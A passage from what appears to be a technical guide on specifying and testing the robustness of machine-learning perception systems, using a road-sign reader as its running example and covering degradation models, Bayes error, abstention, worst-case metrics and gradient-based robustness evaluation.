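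The next step is to choose an operation that imitates each cause. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, selects three of fifteen standard corruptions in this way: random sensor noise, which heat and poor light cause; JPEG compression, which it describes as the most realistic of the fifteen because such files are so common; and defocus blur. It excludes motion and zoom blur because they might change the meaning of a picture. For other kinds of input, the draft ISO/IEC standard mentions low-quality microphones and distant voices for speech recognition, and power-line interference for heart recordings.

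The last step is to measure how often each degradation occurs and how strong it is. A carmaker could fit test cars with a device that measures what share of the lens is covered by dirt, drive them for a winter, and count the kilometres driven at each level of coverage. Counting kilometres rather than trips would fit the EU rule on speed assistance, which also adds up results by distance.

The distribution often has to include the length of bursts of degradation as well as the average rate. Suppose a phone call loses 1% of its packets and each packet carries 20 milliseconds of speech. If the losses are scattered, most gaps last 20 milliseconds and a listener may barely notice them. If the call loses ten packets at a time, each gap lasts 200 milliseconds and can remove a whole syllable.

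Benchmarks usually omit these measurements. Becker and colleagues apply 59 degradations, each at five levels, to the same 5,000 photographs. Using the same number of photographs for each degradation makes the degradations easy to compare, but a plain average of the results would treat rare and common ones as equally likely.

### What a severity level means

Many specifications and benchmarks grade severity from 1 to 5, but these levels are less comparable than they look. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level of the most widely used corruptions changes a picture. The table converts some of their results from decibels into a typical change per pixel (the root mean square), as a percentage of the full brightness range. "Spatter", which imitates splashes on the lens, is closest to the sign reader's problem.

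| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatter | 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 14.3 |
| JPEG compression | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 7.6 | 11.2 | 16.2 | 22.1 | 29.4 |
| Fog | 20.1 | 22.6 | 24.3 | 24.6 | 25.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 19.1 | 23.0 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 12.4 |

The mildest fog changes pixels more than three times as much as the strongest compression. Spatter becomes five times stronger from level 1 to level 2 but only 1.3 times stronger from level 2 to level 3, and elastic distortion gets weaker after level 2. A corruption's name and level also don't fully specify it, because Becker and colleagues found two common programs whose "Gaussian blur" differs at the same level. The table also shows that a Euclidean ball suits fog badly, because a ball large enough for the mildest fog would also contain random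 noise above level 3.

Measuring how much the pixels change does not measure how difficult the input is for the system. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, tested programs that work out a camera's path from its video. In simulated rain, the position error of one program fell from 111.9 metres at level 1 to 87.9 metres at level 5. Heavier rain hides different parts of the scene, and the program happened to estimate the path more accurately. Thomas and colleagues do not conclude that rain helps the program.

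The ends of the scale can be useless for a test. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because degradation at that level often hides the object the model should recognise. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of models can change from one level to the next, which an average over the levels would obscure.

A contract would do better to state severity in physical units, such as the share of the lens covered and the share of light that passes through the film. A limit of "opaque spots on up to 5% of the lens" keeps its meaning even if a software update changes what "spatter up to level 2" means. The supplier can still use a simulator, as long as it reports which physical values the simulator's levels correspond to.

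### Finding the conditions

ISO/IEC describe two ways to list the conditions. Working top-down, developers start with the domain of use and break it down. For a self-driving car, they might divide it into weather, light and road conditions, then divide those further. Working bottom-up, they use field data and failures to find kinds of degradation that nobody had thought of. Under the draft, developers should work top-down at the start of a project, giving the type, variability and intensity of each degradation with a justification, and then correct the list as they learn more. After deployment, they must regularly collect data from actual use and repeat the test with the same thresholds.

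Kang, in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, gives the top-down route a formal basis. Requirements engineers write

$$S, E \models R,$$

which means that if the machine satisfies its specification $S$ and the assumptions $E$ about its environment hold, the requirement $R$ follows. For the sign reader, $R$ is that the driver sees the right limit, and $E$ includes the assumption that the lens is clean. A deviation $\Delta$ turns $E$ into a different environment $E'$, in which $R$ may no longer hold. Developers then have to find a revised machine $S'$ such that

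$$S', E' \models R.$$

Kang points out that in machine learning, changes to pixels have physical causes, such as a knock to the camera, snowfall or a person tampering with a sign. Developers should therefore list changes in the environment first and derive the altered images from them. This also allows remedies outside the network. For a dirty lens, $S'$ might be a better-trained network or the same network with a lens washer.

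Kang suggests finding deviations with the guide words that safety engineers use in hazard studies. An engineer takes each assumption and applies words such as "more" or "not" to it. If the assumption is that a network delivers messages in 50 milliseconds on average, "more" gives a slow network and "not" gives a lost message. If the assumption is that the sign reader's camera has a clear view of the sign for one second, "less" gives a sign that is visible for only a few frames because a lorry blocks it. Nobody can design for every deviation. Kang would expect a self-driving car to handle a failed sensor or extreme weather, but not another car that rams it on purpose.

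The procedure of Shahbeigi and colleagues at York starts from a list of thirty camera noise factors that car engineers had compiled from experience. The list has five groups: differences between individual cameras, changes over time, effects of use, the environment, and interactions with other parts of the car. For each factor, engineers ask whether it alters the brightness of pixels, their position, the frame rate or the number of dropped frames. The procedure then uses situation coverage, a method from the testing of autonomous robots, to list the possible combinations within each group. There are 108 combinations for the effects of use, and 72, 36, 12 and 24 for the other four groups.

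That makes 252 situations, which is manageable only because none combines factors from different groups. A real camera can be old, dirty and in the dark at once, but combining all five groups would give about 80 million situations, and the paper leaves picking out the critical ones to future work. It also excludes factors that affect only the frame rate or dropped frames, because these do not alter the content of a picture. This exclusion is doubtful for a sign reader, which may have only a second of video showing the sign.

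No top-down list can be shown to be complete. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) derives six conditions for one application, including sensor noise, dust and partly hidden objects, but acknowledges that it is difficult to establish whether any are missing. The York group's starting list omits reflections that produce ghost images. Field data can reveal such gaps, but only after the system has met the missing condition and someone has noticed. Kang therefore proposes a monitor that compares conditions in operation with the listed deviations. If the monitor recognises a listed deviation, it starts the planned response. If it doesn't, it starts a more drastic fallback, such as an orderly shutdown.

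### Degradations that occur together

With five types of degradation at five severities each, there are 25 tests of a single type. There are 10 ways to choose two different types and 25 ways to set their severities, which gives 250 tests of pairs. Covering every combination of one to five types takes $6^5 - 1 = 7{,}775$ tests, because each type can be absent or present at one of five severities.

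Types of degradation need to be tested together as well as singly, because two that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. Suppose the sign reader needs at least 30% of a sign's normal contrast. A salt film that halves the contrast leaves 50%, and so does dusk, but both together leave 25%. *Beyond Additive Composition* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on restoring damaged pictures, also treats the effects of coexisting degradations as non-additive. Its benchmark contains all 15 combinations of four factors, at three severity levels.

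The order matters too. *CoRE-UIR* (2026), on satellite and aerial pictures, writes a combined degradation as a chain of operations, in which each works on the result of the one before:

$$x' = T_K(\cdots T_2(T_1(x))\cdots).$$

The order of degradations affects the final image, because blur smooths away noise that is already present but not noise added later. For a car camera, physics fixes most of the order, since fog is in front of the lens, dirt is on it, sensor noise arises behind it, and compression comes last. Pictures on the internet are degraded in no fixed order, so *GlobalForge* (2026), on detecting AI-generated images, builds random chains from seven operations. It allows repeats because people compress and resize the same picture again each time they upload it.

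Testers can't run every chain of degradations, so they have to select. ISO/IEC require tests of "meaningful combinations" but don't define "meaningful". One solution is to start from recognisable situations. *SpaceDG* (2026) uses six, including night capture and a wet lens in motion. Each has one main degradation at its usual strength and the others at a milder level.

Another is to choose the combinations that occur most often, but multiplying the separate frequencies can misestimate how often conditions occur together. Suppose the lens is dirty on 10% of trips and 30% of trips are in the dark. If these were independent, 3% of trips would have both. But suppose both are more common in the three winter months, when the lens is dirty on 31% of trips and 60% are in the dark, compared with 3% and 20% in the rest of the year. The yearly figures are still 10% and 30%, yet about 5% of trips have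 both. A test plan that assumes independence would give dirty lenses in the dark too little weight.

### Whether simulated degradation predicts performance in the field

Most of these tests simulate degradation, and real fog or dirt may affect a network differently. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained all the networks on the same ordinary street pictures, then compared the networks' scores on fifteen simulated corruptions with their scores on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

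On average, the simulation predicted real performance fairly well. The correlation between a network's mean score on the simulated corruptions and its score on the real photographs was 0.759, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between simulated brightness changes and real night photographs. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. The paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks. This is reasonable for the average, but a requirement about fog could not rely on the fog simulation. Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If every network scored exactly 20 points lower in reality than in simulation, the correlation would still be perfect.

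*DispBench* (2025) calls it "a safe assumption" that the result carries over to optical flow, the estimation of movement between pictures, for which no comparable real data exist. The camera-tracking study by Thomas and colleagues suggests more caution. They made 115 degraded versions of one recorded drive and compared two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of the 43 comparisons that used simple image filters. DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 comparisons that used effects based on the depth of the scene, such as fog that thickens with distance. A buyer who tested only with the simple filters would therefore have chosen the tracker that did worse under the more physical effects.

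On real drives in rain and in winter, DROID-SLAM was better than DPVO, as simulations that combined two effects had predicted. On a real evening drive, DPVO was better by 10.85 metres, although DROID-SLAM had been better by 5.51 metres in the simulation. The evidence is limited because there was only one real drive for each condition, and the real and simulated tests used different routes. Which tracker was better also varied by route on clean video, so the route alone might explain the reversal in the evening or the agreement in rain.

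Simulation therefore seems good enough to find weaknesses and compare designs, provided that it imitates the physical cause of a degradation and not just its appearance. If a contract promises a failure rate on the road, testers also need real degraded inputs. For the sign reader, they could mount two cameras side by side, one behind clean glass and one behind glass from a car driven through the winter, and film the same signs. A few hundred pairs of images would show whether a reader that misreads 10% of signs behind simulated salt misreads 10% or 30% behind real salt.

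## The error that noise makes unavoidable, and the option of not answering

If mud hides the part of a sign that distinguishes an 80 from a 60, better software cannot recover that part. So some tolerances are impossible for any system to meet, and it is worth identifying them before signing a contract.

Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any system can reach on given inputs the Bayes error. Suppose the answer is yes or no, and let $\eta(x')$ be the probability that "yes" is right, given the degraded input $x'$. A system that answers "yes" is wrong with probability $1-\eta(x')$, and one that answers "no" is wrong with probability $\eta(x')$. The best system always picks the answer with the smaller probability of error, so its average error is

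$$\text{Err}^* = \mathbb{E}\,[\min\{\eta(x'),\, 1-\eta(x')\}].$$

With more than two possible answers, the best choice is still the most probable one. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, point out that applying this rule exactly requires knowing the probability distributions of the classes, which is rare in practice. We do know these distributions in an invented example.

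### A hazard sensor that sometimes flips

Suppose a sensor outputs 1 if there is a hazard on the road and 0 otherwise. A hazard is present 10% of the time, and noise flips the output with probability $q$. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 readings.

| | Hazard, q = 0.05 | No hazard, q = 0.05 | Hazard, q = 0.2 | No hazard, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 1 | 95 | 45 | 80 | 180 |
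| Sensor reads 0 | 5 | 855 | 20 | 720 |

At $q = 0.05$, there is a hazard in 95 of the 140 cases in which the sensor reads 1, so the best rule is to follow the sensor. This rule gives 45 false alarms and misses 5 hazards, for an error rate of 5%. At $q = 0.2$, there is a hazard in only 80 of the 260 cases in which the sensor reads 1, so the best rule is to ignore the sensor and always answer "no hazard". This rule misses all 100 hazards, for an error rate of 10%, compared with 20% for following the sensor. For any $q$ up to one half, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of $q$ and 0.1. *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source* (Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith, 2015) gives the same limit for any yes-or-no source behind a channel that flips bits.

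No rule can therefore meet a tolerance of 3% with either sensor. The best rule for the noisier sensor is never to warn, which makes it useless as a warning system. This happens because a missed hazard and a false alarm count as equally bad. If a missed hazard counts five times as much, following the noisier sensor gives a weighted error of 20 × 5 + 180 = 280 per 1,000 readings and ignoring it gives 500, so the best rule is to follow it. The choice of distance affects both the lowest possible deviation and the rule that achieves it.

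More information lowers the limit. With three sensors that each flip independently with probability 0.2, the best rule when misses and false alarms count equally is to warn only if all three read 1. This rule misses about 49 hazards and gives about 7 false alarms per 1,000 cases, an error of 5.6% instead of 10%. The improvement depends on the sensors' errors being independent, which would not hold for three pictures taken through the same mud splash, because they all lack the same part of the sign.

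### A measurement with Gaussian noise

The same reasoning works for quantities. Let $X$ be a true value that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10, and let the sensor report $Y = X + Z$, where $Z$ is independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. Both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The estimate with the lowest mean squared error is the average of $X$ given the reading, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Y]$, which here is $0.8\,Y$. Its error, as Gastpar and Sula (2024), in *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems*, show for the general Gaussian case, is

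$$\Delta_0 = \frac{\sigma_X^2\,\sigma_Z^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2} = \frac{100 \times 25}{125} = 20.$$

The lowest possible root-mean-square error is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, so no system can meet a tolerance of 3. To make that possible, engineers would have to reduce the noise to a standard deviation of about 3.1 or average three independent readings. Averaging would lower the minimum error to 2.8.

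Gaussian values are the hardest case. Gastpar and Sula show that, for given variances, the lowest possible error is never above the value this formula gives, but can be well below it. If $X$ can only be −10 or +10, with equal probability, its standard deviation is still 10, but the lowest root-mean-square error falls to about 2.6 and a tolerance of 3 becomes achievable. Speed limits also take only a few values. Whether a tolerance is achievable therefore depends on which true values occur and how often, as well as on how strong the noise is.

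### Sources seen only through noise

Information theorists have studied a more general version of this problem since a 1962 paper by Dobrushin and Tsybakov. In this version, a channel distorts the values from a source. An encoder receives only the distorted values and describes them in a limited number of bits, which a decoder uses to estimate the original values. Information theorists ask how close these estimates can get to the originals.

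According to *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023), Dobrushin and Tsybakov showed that, for long sequences, one can treat this as ordinary compression of the noisy values with a different measure of distortion. The new measure averages over all the true values that could have produced the observation $y$:

$$d^*(y, \hat{x}) = \mathbb{E}\,[d(X, \hat{x}) \mid Y = y].$$

For squared error, Wolf and Ziv (1970), in *Transmission of noisy information to a noisy receiver with minimum distortion*, worked out the best design. The encoder first estimates the true value as well as possible from the noisy one, and then compresses the estimate $V = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Y]$. The total error is a sum of two parts:

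$$\mathbb{E}\,[(X-\hat{X})^2] = \Delta_0 + \mathbb{E}\,[(V-\hat{X})^2].$$

The number of bits affects only the second part. In the Gaussian example, the lowest total error with $R$ bits per value is $20 + 80/4^R$, which is 40 with one bit, 25 with two, 21.25 with three and 20.3 with four. The error approaches 20 but never reaches it. The formula for the sum holds for every output computed from $Y$ alone, so a larger network or faster processor can also reduce only the second part.

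Other measures of deviation don't generally allow such a clean split. For the hazard sensor, the new measure is the probability that the answer is wrong given the reading. Kipnis and colleagues derive the number of bits needed for each error rate in this case, and find that the noisier the observations are, the less each extra bit reduces the error.

### Excess error

The excess error of a system is its error minus the lowest possible error on the same inputs. Suppose one supplier's hazard detector is wrong 6% of the time with the sensor at $q = 0.05$, and another's is wrong 10.5% of the time with the sensor at $q = 0.2$. The first product is better for the driver, but its software has an excess error of 1 percentage point, compared with 0.5 for the second. The second product's main problem is its sensor. In the Gaussian example, a system that outputs the reading unchanged has a mean squared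 error of 25, of which 20 is unavoidable and 5 is excess. Multiplying each reading by 0.8 removes the excess.

A requirement for the whole car should limit absolute error, including error caused by the channel. But a software supplier who has no say in the choice of camera can fairly be held responsible only for the excess over the error that noise makes unavoidable. A carmaker could therefore divide a total tolerance of 6% into 5% for the sensor and 1% for the software. Measuring the excess doesn't identify its cause, which may be too little training data, a network that is too small, or a training method that sacrifices accuracy on clean inputs for robustness.

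If the unavoidable error alone exceeds the tolerance, more training cannot bring the system within it. The carmaker can improve the sensor, keep the lens cleaner, specify the tolerance for fewer kinds of degradation, accept a looser tolerance, or allow the system not to answer.

### How well one can estimate the lowest possible error

Nobody knows $\eta(x')$ outside invented examples, so testers have to estimate the Bayes error from data. One way is to measure how much labelled examples of different classes are mixed together. If the nearest neighbours of many examples have a different label, the classes probably overlap.

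Wheat and colleagues tested several estimators of this type on artificial two-class data, for which they could compute the true Bayes error. The nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate of those that assume nothing about the shape of the classes. It needed at least 1,000 examples per class before the middle 95% of its errors fell within a range of 5 percentage points, and 2,500 if each example consisted of four numbers. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 1,024 numbers. A method based on the distance between the two classes gave an upper bound that was too high by between 1.9 and 17.9 points in 95% of runs in one test with 20 numbers per example. Because a sample can happen to be easy or hard, even the measured error of the theoretically best classifier was up to 1.9 points away from the true Bayes error with 1,000 examples per class.

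Another approach asks many people to label each picture and uses the share who say "yes" as an estimate of $\eta$. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the Bayes error by averaging the smaller of the "yes" and "no" shares over all pictures. The calculation uses only the shares, so the number of pixels doesn't matter, but its accuracy depends on how well the shares estimate $\eta$.

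Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, estimated the lowest possible error rate for sorting CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and other things, using around 50 human labels per picture. The estimate was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing network, so it can't be a true lower limit. They attribute this to the original labels coming largely from full-size pictures, while the people who gave the 50 labels saw only shrunken versions. Similarly, a network may be able to read a dirty road sign that half the people shown it can't.

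Ushio and colleagues get more plausible estimates by first calibrating the shares, adjusting them to match how often each answer is right. But calibrated shares can still give a wrong estimate. For example, if two classes are equally common and perfectly distinguishable, the true Bayes error is zero, yet assigning a probability of 0.5 to every picture is perfectly calibrated and gives an estimate of 50%. Ushio and colleagues prove that with one common method, isotonic calibration, the estimates converge to the true Bayes error if the original shares at least rank the pictures correctly.

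*Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) checks estimators by adding errors to the labels, since the true Bayes error of real data is unknown. If a yes-or-no task has a Bayes error of 2%, flipping a random 10% of the labels should raise it to 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 2% = 11.6%. An estimator that doesn't follow this rise is unreliable. The paper compares seven estimators on six real datasets of pictures and text, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly used artificial data.

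An upper limit on the lowest possible error is easier to get. Apart from sampling error, it is the error of the best system anyone has tested. If one system misreads 4% of signs behind a certain salt film and another misreads 10%, at least 6 points of the second system's error are avoidable. A contract could measure excess error against such a reference system instead of an estimated Bayes error. If the estimate could be off by several points, a clause limiting the excess over it to 1 point would be unenforceable.

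### When a system should decline to answer

A system that can't tell a 60 from an 80 could show the driver no number. The draft ISO/IEC standard accepts this as a form of robustness, since it lets organisations achieve robustness by handing control to an operator. The test then has to measure how accurately the system detects the conditions for a handover. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), likewise covers robustness, intercepting errors and estimating uncertainty in separate chapters.

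*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the basic model to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for declining. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1, and no answer $c$. If $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely answer given the input, giving that answer costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average. Declining costs $c$. The system should therefore decline when

$$p_{\max} \le 1 - c.$$

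(At exact equality, both choices have the same expected loss.) Suppose the hazard sensor has $q = 0.2$ and declining carries a loss of 0.1. If the sensor reads 1, the best answer is "no hazard", which is wrong in 80 of 260 cases, or 31%, so the system should decline. If the sensor reads 0, "no hazard" is wrong in only 20 of 740 cases, or 2.7%, so the system should answer. In 1,000 readings, the system makes 20 errors and declines 260 times, for a total loss of 20 + 26 = 46. Without the option to decline, the lowest possible loss was 100. The best rule now uses the sensor, which it previously ignored, and passes 80 of the 100 hazards on to somebody else.

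*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) develops a similar approach for quantities. The expected squared error of the best estimate is the variance of $X$ given the reading, so a system should decline when this variance is above $c$. In the Gaussian example the variance is 20 for every reading, so declining on some readings leaves the average error on the others unchanged. Declining lowers that error only if some inputs are worse than others and the system can identify them. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 half the time and 5 the other half, a system that could detect the difference could answer only when it was 2. Its root-mean-square error on those readings would be 2, well within the tolerance of 3.

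Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to know exactly in practice. Using the wrong probabilities can lead to many more mistakes. Suppose the cost of declining is 0.4 and the developers assume $q = 0.05$. The system then calculates that a reading of 1 is right 68% of the time, so it follows the sensor and never declines. If $q$ has risen to 0.2, the system is wrong on 20% of readings, twice as often as it would be with no sensor.

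### Limits on both risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers, and risk (more precisely, selective risk) is the average loss on those it answers. If $g(x')$ is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it declines, and $\ell$ is the loss, then

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}\,[g(x')], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\ell \cdot g(x')]}{\mathbb{E}\,[g(x')]}.$$

The sign reader answers all fifty dirty copies and gets 15 wrong, so its coverage is 100% and its risk is 30%. Suppose again that four of the ten dirt patterns are mud and that all its errors on pictures C and D involve mud. If the reader declines to answer whenever a mud detector finds mud, it answers 30 copies and gets 6 wrong, all of them copies of picture E. Its coverage falls to 60% and its risk to 20%. The detector prevents nine errors but also discards eleven right answers. It helps little with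 E, because the reader misreads that picture even through a clean lens.

A specification should limit both risk and coverage. With only a limit on risk, a system could pass by answering nothing but the easiest inputs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* analyses two ways to do this, maximising coverage with a cap on risk and minimising risk with a minimum coverage. A contract can state both limits, for example a risk of at most 3% and a coverage of at least 70%. With the hazard sensor at $q = 0.2$, the rule above meets these limits, with a risk of 2.7% and a coverage of 74%. But if the minimum coverage were 80%, the system would have to answer 60 of the 260 doubtful cases per 1,000 readings, and no system could meet the 3% limit because the lowest possible risk would be 4.8%.

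Each severity range needs its own minimum coverage. If a tenth of all pictures are dirty, a system that declines to answer on every dirty picture but answers on all the others still has an overall coverage of 90%.

Testers can choose the confidence threshold so that the risk stays within its limit with high probability. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes the standard method, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, which ranks inputs by the network's confidence and uses a binomial confidence interval to select a threshold. If a system gives 300 answers above a threshold fixed in advance and 3 are wrong, the observed risk is 1%, and testers can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 2.6%. Testers who try several thresholds need a stricter interval.

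A related method, conformal risk control, limits the expected loss. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), the method assumes only exchangeability, which means roughly that calibration examples and future inputs could swap places without changing the probabilities. New kinds of degradation break this assumption. If testers calibrate the hazard system at $q = 0.05$ and let it answer only when the sensor reads 0, they will measure a risk of 0.6%. At $q = 0.2$, the same rule has a risk of 2.7%. The guarantee is useful for a specification only if the calibration data contain the degradations that the specification covers, in realistic proportions.

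### Whether confidence holds up under corruption

A system could still decline at the right moments if its confidence fell as its inputs got worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with simulated corruptions and on tissue slides from a different hospital system than the training data. As the confidence threshold rises, a classifier answers fewer inputs and may get a larger share of them right. The paper plots accuracy against the share of inputs answered and compares this curve with that of an ideal selector, which discards all wrong answers before any right ones. With an ideal selector, the sign reader would make no errors when answering 70% of its inputs.

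The real curves fell further below the ideal one as the shift grew stronger. This is more worrying than a fall in accuracy, which the ideal curve already allows for. The classifiers also became worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, and the paper calls them "over-confidently wrong". It recommends combining the option to decline with a better ranking of answers or a shift detector.

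Recalibrating the confidence helps little. In the paper's experiments, temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, made the stated confidence more accurate but did not bring the curve closer to the ideal. This is expected, because scaling leaves the answers in almost the same order of confidence, and that order determines which answers a threshold removes. Combining several networks did improve the order. More elaborate confidence measures may not help much either. *ShiftGuard* notes that simple confidence scores have repeatedly been hard to beat in large comparisons once a classifier is well trained, although its own experiments do not include shifted data.

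The other main option is to use detectors of unfamiliar inputs. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that many rules for declining already come from such detectors, and describes changes in the inputs as an underexplored challenge for them. Unfamiliar inputs are also not always unreadable ones. A reader trained on thousands of muddy pictures may treat a fully covered sign as familiar, while a detector may reject a legible sign because it has an unusual frame. Some degradations leave no trace. A 0 from the hazard sensor that should have been a 1 looks the same as a correct 0, so no detector can find the error without a second source of information.

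The person who takes over needs such a source too. At $q = 0.2$, the hazard system hands over 260 of 1,000 cases. If an operator who can see the road is wrong about 5% of them, that adds 13 errors to the system's own 20, for a total error rate of 3.3%. If the operator sees only the sensor's output, the best guess is still "no hazard", which is wrong in 80 of the 260 cases. The total is then 100 errors, the same as without a handover. A driver can usually look at the sign through the windscreen, but a remote operator watching the same dirty camera sees no more than the system does.

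## Worst-case metrics

Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that a system answers correctly under every degradation in the set. Researchers often call it robust accuracy. For $n$ clean pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = f^*(x_i)],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum means that a single failure costs the system the whole picture.

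The sign reader reads all ten dirty copies of A and B correctly. It misreads one copy of C, four of D and all ten of E, so its worst-case accuracy is 2/5 = 40%. Its average degraded accuracy is 70%, and its clean accuracy is 80%.

The measure does not reflect how many patterns cause a failure. If the supplier repaired three of the four failures on D, the average would rise to 76%, but the worst case would stay at 40%. The measure also takes the worst pattern for each picture separately, as if an attacker adapted the dirt to each sign. Dirt on a real lens may stay the same for a whole trip. If the failure on C came from a salt film and those on D from mud, no single pattern would spoil both pictures, and accuracy under the worst single pattern would be 60%. A requirement should state which of the two worst-case figures it limits.

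The 40% figure is exact only because the ten copies are the whole degradation model. If they were a sample from thousands of possible patterns, 40% would be an upper bound for these five pictures, because further patterns could make the reader fail on A or B but couldn't undo the failures on C, D and E. Random sampling lowers this bound slowly. If 1% of all patterns make the reader misread A, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that ten random copies include none of those patterns. Testers would need about 300 copies for a 95% chance of including one, and about 300,000 if only one pattern in 100,000 caused the failure.

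### The smallest alteration and the Lipschitz constant

Instead of fixing a limit and counting failures, testers can look for the smallest alteration that makes the system fail on each picture:

$$r(x) = \min_{f(x') \ne f^*(x)} \text{dist}(x, x').$$

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) uses this definition with the Euclidean distance, but it works for any scale of severity. Suppose the smallest opaque spot that causes a misreading covers 9% of the lens for A, 7% for B, 4% for C and 2% for D. For E it is 0%, because the reader gets E wrong even without a spot. Worst-case accuracy is then 80% for spots of up to 1%, 60% for up to 3% and 40% for up to 5%. Testers have to search all sizes up to the limit, because a stronger degradation isn't always harder for the system. Thomas and colleagues found this with simulated rain in their camera-tracking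 tests.

The Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. For a classifier, $f$ here stands for the scores behind the answer, since the answer itself jumps.

A network with two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are the brightness of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it computes

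$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 - 0.3.$$

It outputs "80" if $y$ is positive and "60" otherwise. For $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0.2$ and $y = 0.5$, so the output is "80". Suppose this is right.

The formula reduces to $y = 2x_2 - 0.3$ if $x_1 \ge x_2$, and to $y = x_1 + x_2 - 0.3$ otherwise. In both cases, changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes $y$ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the Lipschitz constant is 2 when we measure the input by the largest change to any pixel. Since $y$ starts at 0.5, the answer can't change until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.25. A change of that size is also enough, because darkening $x_2$ from 0.4 to 0.15 brings $y$ down to 0, so 0.25 is the smallest change that alters the answer.

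A real network has far too many such cases to list. A common shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the example, each neuron's value changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and $y$ changes by at most the sum of both changes, $4\varepsilon$. This guarantees the answer only for $\varepsilon$ up to $0.5/4 = 0.125$, half the true limit. The overestimate of the change in output tends to grow with every layer. Measuring slopes on sample inputs can instead make the computed limit too high, because the sample may miss the steepest slope.

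Lipschitz bounds are most useful for degradations with only one or two parameters. Suppose engineers can prove that the sign reader's margin, meaning its score for the right answer minus its score for the runner-up, changes by at most 0.2 per degree of camera tilt. If testers check every half degree, any tilt in the range is within a quarter of a degree of one they checked, so the margin there can be at most 0.05 lower. If the margin exceeds 0.05 at every tilt they checked, the sign reader gives the right answer at all tilts in the range.

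### Attacks give an upper bound

An attack searches the permitted alterations for one that makes the system fail. Each one it finds is a confirmed failure, so the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If the attack finds none, there may be none to find, or the search may have missed them.

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel affects an error score. The attacker changes all pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error and, if the result lies outside the permitted set, moves it to the nearest point inside. The attacker then repeats these steps. In the two-neuron network, the gradient of $y$ at the starting point is 0 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, so the attack darkens $x_2$. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, it reaches $x_2 = 0.1$ and $y = -0.1$, and the answer changes to "60". With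 a limit of 0.2, it stops at $y = 0.1$ without finding an input that changes the answer, in this case because no permitted input does.

But if the network first rounded each brightness to a multiple of 0.1, the gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so the attack would never change the input. Darkening $x_2$ by 0.3 would still change the answer. Many published defences looked strong for a similar reason, often without their designers realising it.

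*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network so confident in its answers that the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero. One of the paper's gradient attacks left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. A combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, made a simple gradient attack much more effective.

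AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two follow gradients and adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one tries random changes to square patches without using gradients. On one network, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and all four together reduced it to 18.50% because the others succeeded on some pictures where the best one failed. The network's designers had reported 52.4%.

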